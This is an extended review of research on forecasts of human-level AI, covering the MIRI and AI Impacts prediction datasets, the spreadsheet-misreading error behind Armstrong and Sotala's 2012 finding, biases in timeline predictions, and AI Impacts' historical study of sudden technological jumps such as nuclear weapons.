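The medians all lie between 2030 and 2037, so neither the editing nor the change of measure changed the typical date much. The means vary by 27 years because a few extreme answers dominate them. One person in the collection predicted AI for 3012, which alone would raise the average of sixty dates by about sixteen years. AI Impacts called the means fairly meaningless. The last two columns do not describe a range that any one person gave, since some statements count towards only one of them.

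The caption to the main chart in *Update on all the AI predictions* (Grace 2015) seems to swap the two labels, giving maxIY as the date after which AI is more likely than not. The dataset page defines both labels correctly. The Open Philanthropy Project, now called Coefficient Giving, reprinted the caption on its own timelines page.

The collection drew heavily on a few groups of people, a problem that careful coding could not fix. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 entries and found that 46 of them, about 70%, came from three sources. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 were by a close-knit group of futurists who had mostly met on internet mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a site that MIRI had created, and Yudkowsky had been active on one of the mailing lists. The people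 MIRI paid to search had therefore found many predictions in communities connected to MIRI. Muehlhauser suspected that searchers with friends in machine learning would have produced a rather different list, and he came across several suitable forecasts that were missing from this one.

Muehlhauser also often found that later accounts of a prediction did not match the original. An example is Simon's twenty-year prediction, which Muehlhauser traced to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in face-to-face services and in handling rough physical surroundings, so it is not clear that he was predicting human-level AI. Muehlhauser noted that much of the dataset had been compiled without access to the original sources.

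### The misread column

The dataset page does not reassess Armstrong and Sotala's findings. AI Impacts explained that these were mostly matters of judgement, such as whether two graphs looked different, so a new assessment might differ for reasons unrelated to the new data. *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, an AI Impacts page dated 4 June 2015, already described the similarity of expert and lay opinion as "in doubt" because of errors in the analysis. Almost a year later, Grace (2016) reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the finding of similarity came from a misreading of the spreadsheet.

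Eight columns in the spreadsheet recorded how each person had reached a prediction. They covered causal models, non-causal models such as extrapolated trends, the "outside view" (reasoning from a group of similar cases), philosophical arguments, expert authority, non-expert authority, restatements of earlier predictions, and unclear cases. Grace concluded from the comments and context that "expert authority" applied when an expert had given a date from intuition alone or when a non-expert had relied on the judgement of experts. Armstrong and Sotala had listed expert authority as a prediction method that leaves readers to trust the predictor's judgement, but in their graphs, ten pages later, they used the term for a kind of person.

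Grace had three reasons for believing this. The public spreadsheet had no other column that could plausibly have separated experts from non-experts. It marked 62 predictions as "expert authority" and left 33 unmarked, matching the paper's counts of experts and non-experts. Sotala himself also suggested that this must have happened. Both authors agreed that the finding rested on an error. The cause is less certain, but Sotala had assigned the categories and Armstrong had written the first analysis, so one of them probably misread the other's labels.

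Grace looked at the names and found that the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, Kurzweil and Good each appeared among both the "experts" and the "non-experts". These repeated names made up only a little over 10% of the data, but other people were plainly in the wrong group. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both work on artificial general intelligence, counted as non-experts, while the philosopher Bostrom and the journalist Brad Darrach counted as experts.

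Darrach's entry almost certainly comes from his 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which the 2012 paper cites. In it he quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, according to the histories Muehlhauser consulted, and later called the quotation made up. The article has other problems, including a reference to Alan Turing as "Ronald". If this is the entry, the graph of expert predictions included a journalist's report of a remark that Minsky disowned.

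Grace had not checked everyone's credentials, but she thought about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group and another 30 were doubtful for other reasons. The label was related to real expertise, but too weakly to make the comparison useful. One group combined experts who gave no reasons with non-experts who followed experts, and the other combined experts who gave reasons with most of the remaining non-experts. Because both groups included experts and non-experts, similar graphs would not be surprising even if experts and non-experts held quite different views.

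The two authors also found by accident that predictions resting on authority look much like predictions that come with reasons. Grace doubted that this meant much. Kurzweil sometimes mentions his extrapolations of computing power, but his date stays about the same whether or not he does.

When a reader asked how she had spotted the mistake, she said she did not remember well. She thought she had probably been trying to write a page on experts and non-experts, looked for the relevant column in the data, and found there wasn't one. She could check this only because Armstrong had put the data online.

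### Armstrong's new breakdown

Grace had delayed her post in the hope of classifying everyone correctly and rerunning the comparison, which she thought looked straightforward. She published without doing this so that nobody else would rely on the wrong result. When AI Impacts last updated the dataset page, in December 2020, it still had not re-evaluated the 2012 findings.

Armstrong supplied a partial replacement for her post. AI Impacts had already sorted predictors into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else, and he calculated how far ahead each group's predictions tended to be.

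| Group | Predicting AI in 10–25 years | Predicting AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were incredibly sparse. The percentages in the middle column match 7 of 13 predictions by AGI researchers, 6 of 22 by other AI researchers, 7 of 15 by futurists and 1 of 8 by others. If two of the AGI researchers had given later dates, their share would have dropped from 54% to 38%, so the exact sizes of the gaps mean little. Still, half of the "other" group expected to wait more than 75 years, compared with only one of the 13 AGI researchers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no category of predictor stands out.

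This comparison does not quite test whether experts and non-experts predict alike, because a futurist may or may not be an expert, and "other" is a group of about eight. The claim that they predict alike no longer has evidence to support it, but nobody has shown with this dataset that it is false. AI Impacts noted that even a real match would have been only weak evidence against the experts, because lay people may get their dates from experts.

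### The failed predictions

The misread column did not affect the comparison with failed predictions, which depended only on dates. AI Impacts objected to that comparison for a different reason in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. Predictions that have already failed are not a fair sample of old predictions, because only short-range predictions can fail quickly.

Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, a different group of three people predicts when AI will arrive, and in each group one person says ten years, one says twenty and one says thirty. If no AI has appeared by the end of 2010, all three of the ten-year predictions have failed, along with two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Short predictions are overrepresented among the failures, even though each group made the same mix of predictions.

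If people making predictions in 2010 are added, they would have to make at least nine predictions for the whole collection to show the same 3:2:1 pattern as the failures, with six for ten years ahead, three for twenty and none for thirty. They would have to be much more optimistic than anyone before them. So if the failed predictions look like the full set, this suggests that recent forecasters behave differently from earlier ones, the reverse of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred. The distortion would be slight if the groups of predictions were a century apart, but in the MIRI data the typical prediction and the typical gap between predictions are both around twenty years long.

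A better test is to compare old predictions with new ones, whether or not they have failed. AI Impacts did this with its edited data and found that predictions made before 2000 and those made since had similar distributions of waiting times. For any given waiting time, the share of people who expected AI within it differs by at most about 15 percentage points between the two periods, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the predicted wait was only 0.13. This supports part of Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion on better grounds, since people in 2010 were predicting waits similar to those their predecessors had predicted. But most of the predictions in the collection were made within twenty years of one another, so it is weak evidence about longer periods.

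The six statements from before 1980 are an exception, because all six gave waits shorter than the collection's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of all six doing so would be 1 in 64. The early AI pioneers who named dates were probably more optimistic than later forecasters, though six people who chose to speak in public are a poor guide to what their colleagues thought.

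AI Impacts accepted the steady waiting times as some evidence against forecasters, who seem to have ignored two decades of evidence if they put AI twenty years away in both 1990 and 2010. But it pointed out that a reasonable person can also keep giving the same answer. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, and sees no reason to change that figure, will always say there is a 50% chance of it within twenty years.

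### Twenty years away, and fifty years apart

The claim that people favour dates 15 to 25 years ahead also holds after the correction, but more weakly. It did not depend on the division into experts and non-experts. In the original data, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead. In Armstrong's 2016 breakdown of the edited data, the same percentage fell within a wider range, 10 to 25 years ahead, so the dates appear to be less tightly clustered. He still saw a clear preference for that range in every group except "other". AI Impacts described the evidence for a tendency to predict dates about twenty years ahead as weak, and found little evidence that any such tendency comes from bias.

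Any set of predictions will peak somewhere, and a peak at twenty years does not show why forecasters favored that date. In the 2014 reading group, one participant asked what date a purely self-interested forecaster would choose, and whether twenty years was really the best one. The participant worried that people look at the dates forecasters give and then think of a selfish motive to explain them.

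Armstrong and Sotala's most reliable finding is that forecasters disagree by many decades. The disagreement appears in both versions of the dataset, and it means that many individual predictions must be badly wrong. AI Impacts accepted this but added that the predictions might still be informative when taken together.

Some of the disagreement may also come from differing ideas of "human level". Kruel asked the AI researchers Pei Wang and Nils Nilsson when machines would be roughly as good as humans. Wang took this to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as a person, even if its abilities differ. Nilsson changed the question to when AI could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. Grace said this kind of confusion was one of her main reasons for not trusting the predictions very much. Another was that she could find little reasoning behind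 most of them, and she guessed that people had mainly reported gut reactions.

Armstrong and Sotala had also rejected the idea that people predict that AI will arrive just before they die. That result did not depend on the misread column, and AI Impacts reached the same conclusion by a different method. The wide spread of dates and the earlier research on expert judgement still support Armstrong and Sotala's general advice to be much less certain about any AI timeline.

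### Later citations of the 2012 paper

Grace added a note about the error to her 2015 post in June 2016. MIRI's list of papers edited since their release records a second version of the 2012 paper, dated 3 October 2017, with a note warning readers that the original findings were based on a dataset error. That wording is broader than Grace's correction, which concerned only the comparison of experts and non-experts.

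*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on Google DeepMind's approach to safety, still repeats the claim that expert predictions are "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions", citing a 2015 republication of Armstrong and Sotala's paper. Armstrong and Sotala had accepted nine years earlier that this finding was a mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, uses only their finding that predictions tend to place AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and cautions that it rests on a limited dataset.

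## Which forecasters are optimistic, and by how much

With the misread column set aside, it is an open question whether experts expect AI sooner than other people do. AI Impacts had already looked at this in the spring of 2015, while checking several common complaints about AI predictions. The complaints, which Grace listed in a post that Muehlhauser later quoted, were that people predict AI will arrive in twenty years or just before they die, that AI researchers have always been too optimistic, and that current predictions resemble the failed ones of the past. Grace did not find these very convincing. She worried more about selection bias, since optimists may be more likely to work on AI and early dates may be more likely to get published.

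### How a sample can lean early

The first worry is selection bias. The date a person predicts for AI depends partly on what they know about the field and partly on traits such as general optimism. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that optimists are more likely to become AI researchers, and that the most optimistic of those researchers are more likely to choose to work on AGI.

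Suppose a hundred equally well-informed students each expect AI in a different year from 2021 to 2120, and the ten with the earliest dates go into AGI research. Their median is about 2025, compared with about 2070 for all hundred, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. The other ninety are slightly too pessimistic as a group, with a median of about 2075. This is why AI Impacts expected most of the bias to be in the smaller, self-selected group.

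Sorting people in this way can be a problem because they don't all make the same number of predictions. Of the 41 predictions since 2000 that AI Impacts sorted by group, 29 came from AI or AGI researchers, and 80% of the surveys it had recorded were aimed at the same people.

Publication bias affects which opinions get recorded. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of this century. Only the five who expect AI before 2050 will mention it, because the others have no reason to. Someone who collects predictions from all ten books will find five, with a median in the 2020s, even though the median author expects AI around 2050.

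This could also happen because someone who expects AI in ten years is likely to worry about it more than someone who expects it in a hundred, and so to talk about it more. People also tend to speak up when they think others disagree with them, though that could lead them to publish very late dates as well as very early ones.

Collectors can also bias a list of predictions by leaving out people who say something won't happen by a given date. MIRI's original list included Kurzweil's side of a bet that a computer would pass the Turing test (roughly, pass for human in conversation) by 2029, but not that of his opponent, Mitch Kapor. It also included several predictions of exactly 70 years from a group who had apparently chosen between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". The list left out those who chose the other two answers. AI Impacts tried to remove such cases from its own version.

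### AGI researchers and everyone else

To see how much the groups differed, Christiano sorted the predictors into four categories, mostly from his own knowledge and some online searches. He didn't think he had looked at their predicted dates first, though he probably knew some already. The medians below use minPY, the year by which a statement implies that AI is more likely than not.

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median minPY |
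|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The overall median was 2042. The most useful comparison is between the two groups of researchers, because they are the largest groups. Their medians are 18 years apart, but according to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the gap grows from about five years among the most optimistic members of each group to at least sixty among the least optimistic.

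Eleven of the 13 AGI researchers (about 85%) gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher. If both groups had the same distribution of opinions, a split at least this uneven in that direction would still occur by chance roughly 3% to 6% of the time. The difference is therefore probably real, but 29 people are too few to tell whether it is closer to ten years or thirty. The 3% to 6% estimate also treats the predictions as independent, which is generous because many of these people knew one another.

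The predictions were made over at least twelve years, and AI Impacts had not checked whether AGI researchers gave earlier dates simply because they made their predictions earlier. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because AGI researchers were still more optimistic than other AI researchers when Armstrong later compared the number of years between each prediction and its predicted date.

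The figures for futurists and others are much less reliable. The median of six answers is the midpoint between the third and the fourth, so adding or dropping one person can move it by decades. The sorting may also have produced some of the difference between groups. In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) suggested that Christiano might have been more inclined to call someone a futurist if they sounded confident about futuristic technology.

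The order was different before 2000, when the median prediction was 1988 for seven AI researchers and 2031 for eight futurists, at least partly because many of those AI researchers had made their predictions decades earlier. FHI's survey at a 2011 conference also gives some reason for doubt, since the computer scientists who took part had much the same views as people from other parts of academia. AI Impacts mentioned this result but did not investigate it further.

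Grace considered three explanations for AGI researchers' greater optimism, assuming it is real. They may be close enough to the work to see that human-level AI is coming soon. They may be committing the planning fallacy, underestimating how long their own projects will take. Or optimists may be more likely to choose the field. She found it hard to imagine that this last explanation played no part.

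If AGI researchers predict earlier dates because they know more, other people should move towards those dates, but if they are a self-selected group of optimists, other people should discount what they say. Grace tried to work out how each explanation would affect the graphs. The planning fallacy might shorten every predicted wait by the same fraction. Selection would make the AGI researchers look like the early part of the AI researchers' curve. Greater knowledge might produce a narrower band of dates, or leave out dates that informed people would never choose. These patterns would look fairly similar in practice and all roughly fitted the data, so she could not tell which explanation was right.

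AI Impacts still tried to estimate the size of the selection bias. It reasoned that the bias was probably no larger than the gaps between groups. These were about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more between AI researchers and everyone else. It concluded that predictions as a whole were probably too early by "roughly decades". The argument doesn't support that conclusion, because the gaps set only an upper limit on the bias, which could be far smaller. The larger gap also depends on the six people in the "other" group.

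Grace pointed out that "expert predictions" usually come from some mixture of AI and AGI researchers, and that changing the mixture could move the median by around two decades. The safer conclusion is therefore that a reader who sees a median date for AI needs to know who was asked, even without knowing which group is right.

### Public statements and surveys

Surveys should have less publication bias. People usually decide whether to take part before they see the questions, answering takes little effort, and the answers are usually anonymous. Someone with a dull opinion is therefore about as likely to respond as someone with an exciting one. A reader of *AI timeline predictions* suggested in 2012 that Armstrong separate people who chose to speak out from those who had been asked.

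AI Impacts compared each survey with public statements from similar kinds of people. When a survey's participants were a mixed group, AI Impacts gave a range.

| Survey | Median in similar statements | Median in survey | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel interviews, AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| Kruel interviews, AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09 conference | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
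| FHI conference | 2033–2062 | 2050 | in range |
| Klein, readers of a blog | 2030–2062 | 2050 | in range |
| AI@50 conference | 2051–2062 | 2056 | in range |
| Bainbridge, technology experts | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

The four exact differences average just under ten years. AI Impacts described the gap as on the order of a decade, and elsewhere as less than a decade or zero to two decades. It called the comparison "rough and non-rigorous" and did not try to control for most of the ways the groups might differ.

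The estimate is even more fragile than that wording implies. The table uses 2062 as the median for "other" people, but the group comparison uses 2101 for the same category. AI Impacts kept revising the dataset, which may explain the mismatch. If 2101 is correct, Bainbridge's experts gave a date 16 years earlier than similar public statements, and the average of the four differences falls to zero. The Kruel interviews also count as both a survey and a set of statements, so two of the four differences partly compare people with themselves.

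The true gap may be larger. Survey respondents often give the year by which they think AI has a 50% chance of arriving, while the minPY of a public statement tends to be later than that year.

Armstrong and Sotala had also found that surveys gave later dates, but they had compared statements mostly from recent decades with survey answers entirely from the early 1970s. Grace thought the circumstances were too different for the comparison to reveal much. It is still reasonable to trust surveys somewhat more than public statements because of how people come to answer them, but these data can't establish that the difference is ten years rather than zero or twenty. Comparing surveys with statements also can't show whether optimists are more likely to choose to work on AI, since that would affect a survey of AI researchers just as much as their public statements.

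### Predicting AI just before one's own death

In 2007, Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed the "Maes-Garreau law", that people tend to predict an exciting technology will arrive at about the latest date they could still expect to be alive. Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, had reportedly collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds into computers, and found that each date matched the predictor's seventieth birthday. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that nobody kept her data. Kelly's own small search supported only the much weaker claim that many people expected the technology within their lifetimes.

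Sotala tested the idea on the MIRI predictions by assuming that each predictor would live to 80 and comparing the year of their death with the year they predicted for AI. In the final version of the analysis, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years before or after the predictor's expected death.

Some predictions would fall into that window by chance. Sotala posted an earlier list of these gaps in the comments on *AI timeline predictions*. Six dates fell within five years of expected death and seven fell in the equally long period just before, so there was no peak where the law predicts one. When Sotala counted each person once, 19 expected AI during their lifetime and 27 did not, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these people were mainly hoping to be rescued.

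AI Impacts instead measured the correlation between forecasters' ages and how long they expected to wait for AI. If everyone predicted AI for the year they turned 80, a 30-year-old would expect to wait 50 years and a 70-year-old would expect to wait ten, giving a correlation of −1. In the edited dataset the correlation was −0.017, so age accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in waiting times. A few extreme predictions can hide a modest relationship in a sample this small. AI Impacts allowed that some other effect might be masking the law, but a strong version of it does not fit either analysis.

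The law might still hold for mind uploading, which, unlike human-level AI, could directly save a person from dying. AI Impacts also suggested looking for wishful thinking by checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it sooner.

### Were the early researchers all optimists?

AI Impacts compared waiting times and found that predictions made before and after 2000 were largely alike, which supports the complaint that old and new predictions look the same. The exception was the six statements from before 1980, whose short waits had only a 1.6% probability, or (1/2)^6, of arising by chance. That figure assumes that the six were independent, which they may not have been, because early AI researchers were a small circle. When Marvin Minsky said in 1961 that machines might surpass people within a lifetime, for example, he added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed.

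A larger sample from the period looks less optimistic. In a 1972 poll reported by the AI researcher Donald Michie, 27% of the computer scientists who answered expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them to take longer. The median answer was 50 years. AI Impacts compared this with ten surveys made since 2005 and found that only two had a median further away, so the 1972 respondents were no more optimistic as a group than researchers forty years later. The poll apparently offered no choices between 20 and 50 years, so its median is imprecise. But it had 63 respondents, about ten times the number of early statements in the MIRI collection. The optimism of those statements may largely reflect who chose to make them.

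In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) came to a similar view after reading several histories of the field and tracking down many of the original predictions. He thought hype about human-level AI had peaked between 1956 and 1973, and later writers often exaggerated how much there had been. Most early publications on AI did not mention how soon it might match people. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about timing.

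He did find some sceptics. Claude Shannon, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, John McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to be more optimistic about computers. Pierce, who had opened his lecture by admitting that he was no expert on them, was "not at all converted". By the late 1970s McCarthy himself was telling reporters that AI would take anywhere from five to 500 years.

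AI became fashionable again in the early 1980s, but Muehlhauser thought most of this excitement was about "expert systems", programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. The MIRI search found only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, all based on trends in computing power. The term "AI winter" came from AI researchers, who used it at a 1984 panel to warn their colleagues against overclaiming. So the history contains only one clear period in which prominent researchers were far too optimistic about human-level AI.

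Muehlhauser also asked whether he would have been fooled at the time. He guessed that he might well have been if he had spent less than 15 hours on the subject and talked mainly to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours of serious study, he thought he would probably have agreed more with Shannon and Pierce. This is difficult to judge because he already knew what had happened.

### A default answer

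Muehlhauser was wary of drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the individual predictions, because most of them came from three narrow sources, one of which was Kruel's interviews. Kruel's interviewees were fairly varied, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, a historian and a neurobiologist. But they had all answered much the same questions within about two years, so their answers were more like a single survey than 23 independent predictions. Many forecasters had probably also seen the same projections of computing power by Moravec and Kurzweil. Muehlhauser suspected that these had influenced a good deal of expert opinion. If so, agreement between the experts and the hardware trends is weaker evidence than it looks.

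Muehlhauser also thought the complaint about "twenty years away" had a more plausible version. People who have no idea when a technology will arrive may generally say 10 to 50 years, because anything under ten seems too soon when nobody can see how to build it, and anything over fifty seems overconfident unless they can point to a specific obstacle. Judging by eye from Grace's chart, he thought the median predicted date had moved about one year later with each calendar year, while staying 10 to 50 years away.

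Either a default answer or a belief that AI has the same chance of arriving every year would produce this pattern, and the dates alone aren't enough to tell which. Muehlhauser had some reason to suspect a default answer from his conversations with other forecasters. Even when he seemed to change someone's mind about part of their argument, such as how much weight to give past failures, their overall estimate rarely moved. He wondered whether the same was true of his own estimate.

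In 2015, Muehlhauser proposed collecting old long-range forecasts for other technologies, such as space flight, self-driving cars and quantum computers, to see whether people gave the same range for those. He later looked at the track record of long-range forecasting more generally in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), but found it difficult to learn much of value, partly because many of the old forecasts were too vague to score.

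## Historical cases of sudden technological jumps

AI Impacts also studied how other technologies had progressed, rather than old forecasts about them. It wanted to know whether AI would improve gradually up to human level or get there in a jump. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about a similar question.

Whether AI progress will be gradual or sudden affects which other evidence is worth collecting. On 9 January 2015, the day the blog opened, Grace (2015) pointed out that people who expect gradual progress can extrapolate from how quickly AI systems get better or replace workers. These indicators are much less useful if most of the progress comes at once. A jump would also be more likely to take people by surprise and to give one company or country a decisive lead.

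People who expected a jump had reasons specific to AI. One good idea can greatly improve a program, new software can spread without new factories, the basic ingredients of intelligence may be simple, and AI systems may start to improve themselves. But if large jumps are rare in technology generally, anyone who predicts one for AI has to show that AI is unusual, and people preparing for AI can rely more on warning signs.

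### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts uses "discontinuity" for progress far above what the earlier trend would have led people to expect. It measures the size in years: how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same progress, minus the time it really took. For something that grows by a steady percentage, this is

size = (doublings in the jump × earlier doubling time) − years elapsed.

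Suppose the power of a kind of engine doubles every 10 years, then rises eightfold in a single year. That is three doublings, or 30 years of progress, so the new engine is about 29 years ahead of trend. If the earlier growth was linear, the calculation uses units instead of doublings. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that rises by two units a year, then goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years of progress, which puts it 95 years ahead of trend. AI Impacts called a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and anything above that "large".

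The measured size of a jump depends heavily on the curve fitted to the earlier data. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) illustrates this with suspension bridges. The record span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 metres, which would have taken over 130 years at that rate. A curve of steady percentage growth through the same two endpoints puts the bridge only about 54 years ahead.

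AI Impacts assumed that trends were linear or exponential unless they were very clearly something else, and its researchers judged by eye when a new, faster trend had begun. These choices can greatly affect the results. Under the usual assumptions, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped more than ten years ahead of trend eleven times between 1637 and 1876. But the growth looks more like a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster towards infinity at a fixed date, and there were no jumps relative to that curve. The huge steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the usual trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. The hyperbola is also flawed, because it implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s.

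Because some trends were noisy or ambiguous, a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established pattern, and AI Impacts called those that did "robust". The *Great Eastern*'s jump qualified even though it nearly disappears under the better-fitting curve, so the results still depend on judgement even with this label.

### Nuclear weapons

By Grace's account, the same weight of explosive that could blow up one tree stump in the year 800 could blow up a little over three by the 1930s and about nine thousand a decade later. Explosive power per unit of mass had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, then doubled more than eleven times at once. At one doubling every 550 years, eleven doublings would take about 6,000 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* now puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate,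 and its other fits all gave more than 3,000.

The size of a jump depends heavily on the measure. Grace (2015) noted in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* that energy per dollar may be a better measure if the aim is to make explosives cheap rather than light. In 2014 dollars, TNT at 1920 prices cost about $10,500 a ton. AI Impacts estimated that the first nuclear bombs cost $16,800 to produce per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 including development. On this measure, the bomb may not have been an improvement.

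These estimates are rough, and AI Impacts called its evidence weak. The production cost comes from an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral that his bomb had cost "about $25 million". The prices for conventional explosives cover only the explosive material, so they understate the cost of ordinary bombs. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a later post that relies partly on the same estimate, estimates that nuclear weapons cost about as much as firebombing during the war but were about ten times cheaper by 1950. So the cost of destruction also fell quickly, but over several years.

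In *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015), Grace tried to explain the jump. Chemical and nuclear reactions release energy on very different scales, with almost nothing in between. Compressed hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel in her table, stores 142 megajoules per kilogram, and the poorest nuclear source stores about 580,000. But a powerful principle doesn't always produce a jump. The first jet-propelled cars to beat ordinary ones were only slightly faster, and later ones kept improving. Grace suggested that nuclear weapons could not start out weak in the same way because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, the critical mass.

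A reader objected that very weak nuclear weapons can be built, such as the American Davy Crockett, which had the force of only ten tons of TNT. Another commenter replied that Grace probably meant power per unit of mass, and that by this measure the Davy Crockett looks much more like other nuclear weapons. No one answered whether a weak bomb would have been much easier to build in 1945.

Yudkowsky had used nuclear physics as an analogy for AI. A pile of uranium does little as people add to it, until it reaches critical mass and the reaction runs away. He thought that a machine's intelligence might similarly reach a level where it starts to improve itself very quickly. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, pointed out that this analogy is about what happens inside one pile or one machine, while the 6,000-year jump is about the history of weapons. Fission was discovered in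 1938. Even if bombs had improved gradually from then until 1945, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. Grace concluded that critical mass could explain very little of the jump, and that the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, which explains most of it, has no obvious counterpart in AI.

### Superconductors and penicillin

The other large jump on the early list was in superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Progress towards warmer superconductors had been slow, and physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature. Grace first estimated a jump of about 150 years in 1986. With fuller data, AI Impacts put the 1986 material 26 years ahead of trend and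 a related one, found in 1987, 140 years ahead. The record temperature then kept rising at 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before. Grace later told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *How well can we actually predict the future?*, that both of her big cases involved discovering something new in nature.

Grace (2015), in *Penicillin and syphilis*, did not find a clear jump in the treatment of syphilis, although penicillin had also seemed a likely candidate. The older treatment with arsenic and bismuth already cured about 90% of patients who completed it, and penicillin did no better at first. US deaths from syphilis fell by 98%, but the decline was spread over decades.

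Penicillin's great advantage over the older treatment was that patients could tolerate it. The older treatment took about a year of injections with dangerous side effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough to be cured. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone finished. Grace estimated that, counting cures among everyone offered treatment, penicillin might have been worth thirty years of progress or more, but she could not find the data to check and left it off the list of jumps.

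AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) returned to the question with better figures. The largest departure from trend in US deaths equalled five years of progress and came around 1940, two years before the country had enough US-made penicillin to treat ten people. The largest change in the number of cases, in 1944, equalled only four years of progress, though the case data began just three years earlier. Penicillin hugely reduced the burden on patients, but this did not stand out from the recent trend because another huge improvement had come shortly before. The drug salvarsan had replaced mercury only in 1910, and mercury treatment could last for years and often killed people.

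### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

In August 2015, *Introducing research bounties* (Grace, 2015) offered strangers $50 to $500 for each new example of a sudden jump, with about $500 for an example as good as nuclear weapons. AI Impacts then knew of two good cases and one moderate one. It preferred jumps that were large, happened in less than a year and affected a broad category of things. The researchers also asked on Facebook and Quora and searched Google for pictures of abrupt-looking graphs. They collected about ninety suggestions, then looked for historical data on the natural measures each one might have affected. They never finished examining around fifty of the suggestions, often because they could not find data.

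A search like this can't show how common jumps are. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 technological trends contain a large jump, and that people send in 20 of those 30 along with 20 others that only sound dramatic. Half of the resulting list would contain jumps, although the true proportion is 3%. AI Impacts therefore treated its frequencies as a loose upper bound. The true frequencies could still be higher, because it studied some trends over short periods and could have missed jumps outside them.

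Grace had at first concluded the opposite from the search, because many suggestions turned out not to be jumps. In 2016 she told Kumar that big jumps were "fairly rare" and should not be the default expectation. In 2020 she thought she had read too much into the difficulty of finding them, since better suggestions had arrived and the team had come across jumps where it was not particularly looking.

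### The finished investigation

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) began as a short list and reached its full form in April 2020. Its main authors were Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty trends had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had at least one of more than a hundred years. In all, 63 events produced jumps, but 48 of these were in trends too short, noisy or irregular for a jump to be very surprising. Of the other 15 events, five produced jumps of between ten and a hundred years, and ten produced jumps of more than a hundred.

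| Year | Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Same | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
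| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per unit of mass | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
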